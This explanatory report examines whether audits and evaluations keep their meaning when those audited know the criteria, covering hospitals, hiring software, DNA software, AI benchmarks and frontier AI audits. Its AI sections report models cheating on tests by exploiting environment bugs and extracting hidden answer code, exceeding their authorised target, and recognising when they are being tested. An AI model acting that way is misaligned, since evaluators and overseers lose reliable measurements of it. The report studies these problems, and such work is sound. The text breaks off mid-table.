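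Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, beginning in July 2010, and nearly all reported figures close to 100 per cent. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

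Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and patient-safety researcher, replied in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Staff can tick the boxes in seconds, but getting a surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse takes training and local leadership, and three months is a short time to put either in place. On this view, we can learn much more from the study about self-reported compliance than about the checklist.

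The statistics also don't rule out a useful benefit. The interval around the estimate runs from 20 per cent lower odds of death to 3 per cent higher, which excludes a fall as large as the pilot's but not a smaller one. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Teams may also have done what they reported, with little effect because Ontario's hospitals were already confirming identities and counting sponges before the checklist was introduced. Nobody watched a sample of the operations, so the study can't distinguish teams that only ticked the boxes from teams that carried out the checks but gained little from them.

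Later results from South Carolina support Leape's emphasis on how hospitals introduce the checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied a voluntary programme that helped surgical teams adapt the checklist and practise using it. At the 14 hospitals that completed it, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while at the other 44 they rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be unusual in other ways, so the checklist may not account for all of the difference.

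### What separates useful self-checks from hollow ones

These studies cover different industries, and none varied one condition at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is partly a judgement. Independent verification seems to matter most. Nursing homes with more stars from inspectors tended to have fewer complaints, but this link was mostly absent for stars based on unverified figures. Ontario's hospitals reported on themselves, with no observer in the operating theatre.

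The value of checking oneself also depends on the consequences of an honest bad report. An Ontario hospital that admitted to using the checklist in 80 per cent of operations would have looked worse than its neighbours and gained nothing. A company that reported its own violations under the Audit Policy could escape much of its fine, and the threat of inspection gave it a reason to look for them. Without that threat, leniency would have given companies little reason to come forward. Inside an organisation, too, an internal auditor will soon find fewer faults if the plant manager loses a bonus for each one.

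It also matters whether the criteria describe results or documents. Ahearn and Parsell (2025), in *The Inspection of Marketised Models*, draw a similar distinction in Australian social services between compliance data, which record whether a service has the right procedures and policies, and effectiveness data, which record what happens to the people who use it. From the websites of 50 large charities and interviews with 20 leaders and experts, they conclude that services competing for clients in government-funded markets mostly undergo audits, while those funded by block grants mostly undergo outcome evaluations. An audited service can improve its compliance data without anyone learning whether its clients are better off.

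However, criteria that describe results are not enough by themselves. Some of the nursing homes' quality measures rightly concerned residents' health, but the homes supplied the figures. Documents are easier for an auditor to check, but confirming that a spill plan exists and is signed doesn't show whether the bank would hold the contents of the tank. Self-monitoring is most likely to improve both the work and the audit when staff expect an outsider to measure the bank, and when they lose less by reporting a crack than by leaving it for the outsider to find.

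## Do evaluations of AI models keep their meaning when developers prepare for them?

An AI developer that publishes test scores for its new model has usually run the tests itself, chosen the settings and written the report, much as the nursing homes supplied their own staffing figures. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer may know every task in advance, whereas a school facing inspection knows only the standards.

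Developers can also run a benchmark repeatedly on early versions of a model and use the scores to decide which version to keep and what to train next. This helps them monitor their own work, but many such choices can fit the model to the test even if nobody trains it on any of the test questions.

The training data may contain the questions too. Language models learn from collections of text, much of it from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several such collections. In one with text up to 2022, it found 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 32.6 per cent of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Newer benchmarks were absent from older collections but gradually appeared in later ones. A match means that a model could have learned the answer, but it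 doesn't prove that any particular model did.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the test settings as on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the score drops to 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. Both figures are accurate, but rival developers could not use the harness behind the higher score, so a reader comparing companies needs the lower one.

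Reports often leave out such details. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The newest of these reports dates from February 2025, so current ones may be better.

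### Leaked answers, practice and selective reporting

A score can rise because the model has seen the answers (contamination), because it has practised on similar tasks, or because the developer published only its best results.

*CoEval* (2026) shows how contamination can reverse a ranking. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. This raised its score on them from 62.5 to 100 per cent, above the 84.5 per cent scored by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 per cent and the small model scored 74.

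Before this training, the small model had scored 53 per cent on the fresh questions. Training raised its score by 37.5 points on the public questions and by about 21 points on the fresh ones, which it had never seen. It may have learned some science, or just how to answer that type of question. Either way, memorising the answers produced some improvement that evaluators using a held-out test would count as real.

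Practice on similar tasks is easier to defend. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company that wants its model to repair software has good reason to train it on thousands of repairs. But this training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and a reader may take a high score there as a sign of good judgement in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of whether such scores reflect general judgement, run by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

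Selective reporting can raise a published score without changing the model. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of Thai legal questions, describes an audit of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The audit found that companies had privately tested dozens of variants of their models and published the best. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good variants, and chance moves each score up or down by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 scores will be almost 4 points too high on average, so a rival that tested only one equally good model would appear to be that far behind.

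### Software repair and SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair released in 2023, has had trouble with leaked answers and faulty questions. Each problem comes from a bug or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the original description and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

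The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

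The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult problems, and amounts to about 82 of them, or 16 per cent of the full set. If inside knowledge were needed to pass those 82, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent. The best models were already scoring close to 84 per cent.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having one model question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how many they had seen or how much this had raised their scores.

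Leaked answers help a model more when the tests are flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A poor programmer who remembered the fix could pass such a problem, which a skilled one who had never seen it would probably fail. The likelihood ratio of a pass on that problem may therefore be below 1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. But earlier models may have solved some of them too, so leaks need not explain the whole gain.

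OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

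Broken tasks can raise or lower scores. Some had overly strict tests, misleading descriptions or missing requirements, which make good models fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks.

The published figures imply that broken tasks can't explain most of the rise. If 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. The early score of 23.3 per cent means 170 passes, so the best model then passed at most 33 per cent of the sound tasks. The later score means 587 passes. Even if these included every broken task, the later model passed 368 sound ones, or 72 per cent. It must also have passed at least 75 broken tasks, because only 512 are sound.

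The rest of the rise could still come from leaks or better programming. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro in February, it found that leaks were much rarer than in the Verified set, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But a model can also look up an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

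Independent repetition does not solve this problem. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4 in its own setup. This suggests that OpenAI reported the result honestly, but any faults and leaks in the tasks also affect the repeated test.

New tests give better evidence of real progress, and one such test comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into, and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error made the test easier by giving the models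 more initial access than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the newer models were still clearly better on a network that did not come from any public benchmark.

### One model, three estimates

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

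| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so the length of these tasks is above the model's horizon by the first method, equal to it by the second and well below it by the third.

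METR normally counts cheating as failure. This helps show whether a model will do a job as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

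The choice also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure equals nearly seven working weeks.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

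METR does not accuse OpenAI of preparing the model for its tasks. The model found the loopholes by itself, whereas in the schools and hospitals people did the gaming. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have found less cheating. Five months later, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

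### What a score supports about ranking

Contamination distorts the ranking of models only if some gain more from it than others, as with inflated school test scores. An early warning came in 2024 from GSM1k, a private imitation of a public arithmetic benchmark. According to *NitiBench+*, several model families scored up to 13 per cent lower on the private version.

Later evidence is more reassuring about rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks, on paraphrases of them and on newly written equivalents. A model that has memorised a question's wording should do worse on the paraphrase. Rankings on the original questions and the paraphrases correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With the new questions, the correlation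 was 0.972.

To check that the method could detect contamination, Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One of these fell 17 places on arithmetic when the wording changed. Among the public models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the paraphrases and the new questions. The largest advantage was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on arithmetic, at 16 points over the paraphrases and 6 over the new questions.

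The study has important limits. Its models come from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which are several generations old. They also range from small models to one with 110 billion parameters, and such large differences in ability keep a ranking stable even if some scores are inflated. Readers usually care more about the order of the few best models, whose scores may be only a point or two apart. Xiao and Cheng warn that a developer could evade the method by training on paraphrases too, and that it may miss memorisation in newer reasoning models. The method also can't detect contamination that helps every model equally, so the title's claim that contamination inflates scores rests on earlier research.

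Several benchmarks from 2026 have a public part and a private part, and models rank almost identically on both. The correlation was above 0.98 for *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, and about 0.97 for *GIM* (2026), which tested 47 model configurations on tasks that combine several mental skills. For the 13 models in *NitiBench+*, it was between 0.97 and 0.99. These results are weak evidence that benchmarks keep their meaning when developers prepare for them, because the public parts were new and developers had presumably had little time to train on them. They mainly show that the two parts were equally good tests to begin with, so they are a useful baseline for detecting later contamination.

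*KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a competition for systems that answer questions from documents. Entrants could see their scores on the public questions, which makes the contest closer to the situation of developers preparing for an evaluation. The teams that led on the public questions generally stayed competitive on the private ones, but scores near the top shifted more between the two sets than scores lower down.

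Rankings can also fail without contamination when a test becomes too easy, or "topped out", as American hospital regulators would call it. On an older test of materials science, two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent. *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder test of the same field, separates them by 18.7 points.

Published scores are therefore reasonable evidence that one model is better than another at a particular kind of task if the gap is large, both models ran with the same settings, and neither score is close to the maximum. A lead of a point or two in a developer's own announcement is weak evidence.

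### What a score supports about absolute level

A score is much weaker evidence of how well a model will do a real job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's records of its own research also support this. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet in June, even by METR's lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of METR's 11-hour tasks. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and partly different models, but a manager who planned around METR's figure would expect the agents to complete more of OpenAI's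 research tasks than they did.

The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear test of success. This is probably a large part of the explanation, and it would apply even if no developer had prepared for any benchmark. Success rates within OpenAI also ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. The same records show real improvement, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23 per cent in March.

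A score can still indicate a model's level of ability when the test closely resembles the job. A company that wants to fix bugs in open-source software can learn something from SWE-bench, once it allows for leaks and broken tasks. It will learn much less about whether the model can decide which bugs are worth fixing.

### What a score supports about safety

A safety claim is harder to support because it concerns what a model will not do. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that average scores are the wrong kind of evidence for such a claim because rare failures matter most. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level), or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

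Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry, since the reassuring result is the less reliable one. When a model breaks into AISI's simulated network, testers learn that it can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's caution that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits.

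Developers also design some safety tests themselves. After an incident in July 2026 involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may well be real, but if OpenAI trained the newer model on similar situations, it may behave less well in different ones, and a reader can't tell from the score.

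Small choices by the tester can affect the result of an evaluation as much as the model being tested. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) examines automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a panel of other models scores the result from 1 to 10. With the same models under test, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing when the auditing model could read records of the other model's behaviour on a related benchmark. In another pairing, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditing model had a real software project to draw on.

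Outside checks could catch some of these problems, but they seem to be rare in published research. Navaie read ten papers on making AI systems safe, and none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. Only one person read the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

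## What have required audits of AI systems and developers verified so far?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which test scores to publish, but employers in New York City have less freedom when they use AI to choose staff. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred them from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the software. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

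### What a New York bias audit calculates

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.8. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

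American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule), but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law if it publishes the figure, although it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The calculation leaves out age and disability. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often do. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor can examine other features of the software but does not have to. Nobody has to check, for instance, whether it picks people who can do the job, and software that chose applicants at random would usually get ratios close to 1.

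Employers set their own cut-offs, so an audit that compares how many men and women score above the median can also miss disparities in who is selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the audit would not reveal.

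Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. This can change the results considerably. In an invented example, the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's. But if another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the true ratio would be 0.64.

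Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group in turn and found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

The law allows audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. That result would be much the same whether the software was fair or biased, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

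Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same product. A reader often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. That employer may set a stricter cut-off than the others, so its own ratios could be quite different from the pooled ones.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's decision. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one needs an audit.

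Because the definition is public, an employer can avoid meeting it by telling recruiters to give the software's score no more weight than the interview. The Chilean purchasing officers did something similar when they moved away from auctions. The employer breaks no rule, and the software may be as biased as before. Other employers may never have relied much on the score.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered software until most companies considered theirs exempt. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of how employers reason than of how many are exempt.

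Researchers have found few published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including 11 that had published both. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

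These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere.

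### What employers publish and what they keep back

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about a third of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one. The two studies also covered different periods.

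Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish mainly favourable audits. Auditors told them that many, perhaps most, products on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the software.

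An employer with a poor audit result has a good reason not to publish it. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while the published ratios could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

Even when employers publish selectively, a ratio of 0.95 shows that the software selected the two groups at similar rates, provided the auditor used the employer's own recent data. But selective publication makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general. A missing audit is some evidence of bias, but only weak evidence, because so few employers publish. Suppose 20 per cent of employers with fair software publish an audit and 2 per cent of those with biased software do. A reader who began at even odds and found no audit should still be 45 per cent confident that the software is fair.

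New York's state comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

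The comptroller called these problems potential, so some may not be violations. The comptroller found them in the same published documents the department had read, and did not need special access to the software. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. A separate city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

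### DNA software that meets its standard

American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. An analyst enters data from the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the sample data would be if the suspect were a contributor, divided by how probable they would be if the suspect were not. By March 2025, laboratories worldwide had used STRmix, one of the two leading products, in more than 690,000 cases.

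A laboratory must test the software on its own equipment and samples before using it in criminal cases. These tests should show which kinds of sample the software analyzes reliably, since it may work well on a sample from two people and badly on a faint one from four. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully.

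ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by a body of forensic scientists, sets out how to do the testing. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat the laboratories' tests as audits and ask whether following the standard achieves what its developers wanted. They chose five public reports from different years, covering laboratories of various sizes and several versions of the software.

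They first checked each report against the formal requirements and concluded that all five could count as compliant. Next, they used the standard and its factsheet to list what the standard's developers hoped each stage of an audit would achieve, from choosing what to test to communicating the findings. They then looked for places where the reports fell short of those aims, and for the wording in the standard that allowed it.

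The reports fell short at every stage. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the work done by people, but the reports mostly measured how the software performed. An analyst's estimate of the number of contributors can change the result a great deal, and a test that supplies the correct number can't show the effect of a wrong estimate.

The standard's developers also intended laboratories to use test failures to set limits on when analysts may use the software. None of the five reports set such limits or described errors as failures. They also left out details an outside expert would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues trace these gaps partly to undefined terms and to requirements that laboratories "address" or "consider" a matter, which a laboratory can do for faint samples, for example, without testing any.

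Five reports are too few to show how common this is, and another reader might judge some of them non-compliant. Although the study does not show that the software gave wrong answers in any case, it does show that compliance with this standard is weak evidence that a laboratory has tested the important conditions. At least one court, in *United States v. Anderson*, has nevertheless counted compliance in favour of admitting the results.

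If careful and careless laboratories can both comply easily, a judge learns little from a pass, even when nobody games the standard. Forensic laboratories know they must test their software but can argue about what counts as a test. New York's law, by contrast, has a fairly exact formula, but employers can argue about whether they need an audit.

### What auditors of frontier developers would check

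Outsiders have so far assessed frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, mainly on terms the companies negotiated themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the whole company. An auditor would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would also cover how managers make decisions about safety, and systems the company uses only internally, since these can cause harm too.

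The proposal has four assurance levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed under any audit available today.

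The paper's executive summary recommends that audit criteria "should be protected against gaming". It suggests, for example, letting auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Auditors would follow a standard process but could change their methods and widen the audit when they found a problem. A company would then know what kind of audit to expect without knowing every test.

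Brundage and colleagues say auditors need access to the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. One reason for such broad access is that developers may know the tests. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell this from a real improvement.

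An auditor with deeper access has other ways to check, such as searching the training data for the test questions, or training the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's internal test results, which can show them where to look. These checks are harder to prepare for than a list of questions, though a company could still withhold documents.

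The timing of an audit raises a similar problem, because developers change their systems so often that a finding can be out of date within weeks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that overstated its results by five percentage points but reported honestly whenever it knew an audit was due, so the auditor saw no overstatement. When the schedule was private and the company overstated its results throughout, the auditor caught it in every run. The researchers specified the behaviour in the simulation in advance and used no data from real companies.

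Audit requirements for frontier developers are only beginning to appear. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, which can identify them but can't show whether they find faults. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

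### Whether to start with a checklist

A checklist would set a common minimum standard for these audits. If every developer has to show that it restricts access to its models' files and has a procedure for reporting serious incidents, a missing item is easy to see. A developer that can't meet a short list of public requirements probably has worse problems as well.

Audits are also easier to compare when auditors answer the same questions. In New York, 54 per cent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. Gerchick and colleagues could see that auditors had interpreted the formula differently only because the rules specified one. If each auditor had chosen a different measure of bias, readers could hardly have compared the results.

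AI auditing is also a young field. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under Local Law 144, argue that without agreed procedures audit quality will vary and auditors may be liable for giving false assurance. They favour having the company run the tests and the auditor check how well it ran them, because they think auditors can't judge their own testing impartially. This arrangement is cheaper for a large company with its own audit team, but they admit that direct testing by the auditor may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues work for a firm that sells audits, and some contributors to the frontier proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems.

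The objection to a checklist is that a developer could pass with a written incident procedure that nobody follows, just as a factory can hold a certificate for a management system it barely uses. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The DNA reports suggest that this can happen without bad faith, since a laboratory may sincerely believe it has done what the standard requires. A pass can then do harm if it leads a judge, or a government buying AI systems, to ask fewer questions.

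A checklist seems a reasonable starting point for things an auditor can check directly, such as who can copy a model's files. It is a poor way to establish that a model is safe, because nobody yet knows what the list should include. Experience so far also suggests that the wording of the items matters as much as the choice of items. A requirement to test a model under specified conditions and publish the failures is harder to meet with a token effort than a requirement to consider the model's risks.

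No data yet show whether frontier audits predict incidents, because hardly any full audits exist to compare with what happened later. The first annual audits under the Illinois law are still more than a year away, and with so few frontier developers, it could take many years to learn whether those with better audit results have fewer serious failures.

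## How can an audit stay informative when its criteria are known?

A regulator can publish every requirement and still keep secret which ones the auditor will check this time. Organisations then know the rules in advance, but they can't pass by preparing for only 20 out of 100 requirements. Readers of the audit can also calculate how much a clean result should reassure them.

### Publishing the list and hiding the draw

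Suppose a hospital fails to meet 10 per cent of the requirements on a long list. Each check that the auditor picks at random has a 90 per cent chance of landing on a requirement the hospital meets. The chance that *n* checks find at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Ten checks find a failure about 65 per cent of the time, and 22 checks about 90 per cent. The length of the list hardly changes these figures. With only 100 requirements, they rise slightly, to 67 and 93 per cent, because the auditor doesn't draw the same requirement twice. A regulator can therefore publish a thorough list without hiring many more inspectors.

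The value of a clean result also depends on how often sound hospitals get one. Suppose a sound hospital fails 1 per cent of the requirements and an unsound one 10 per cent.

| Rule for passing | Sound hospitals that pass | Unsound hospitals that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
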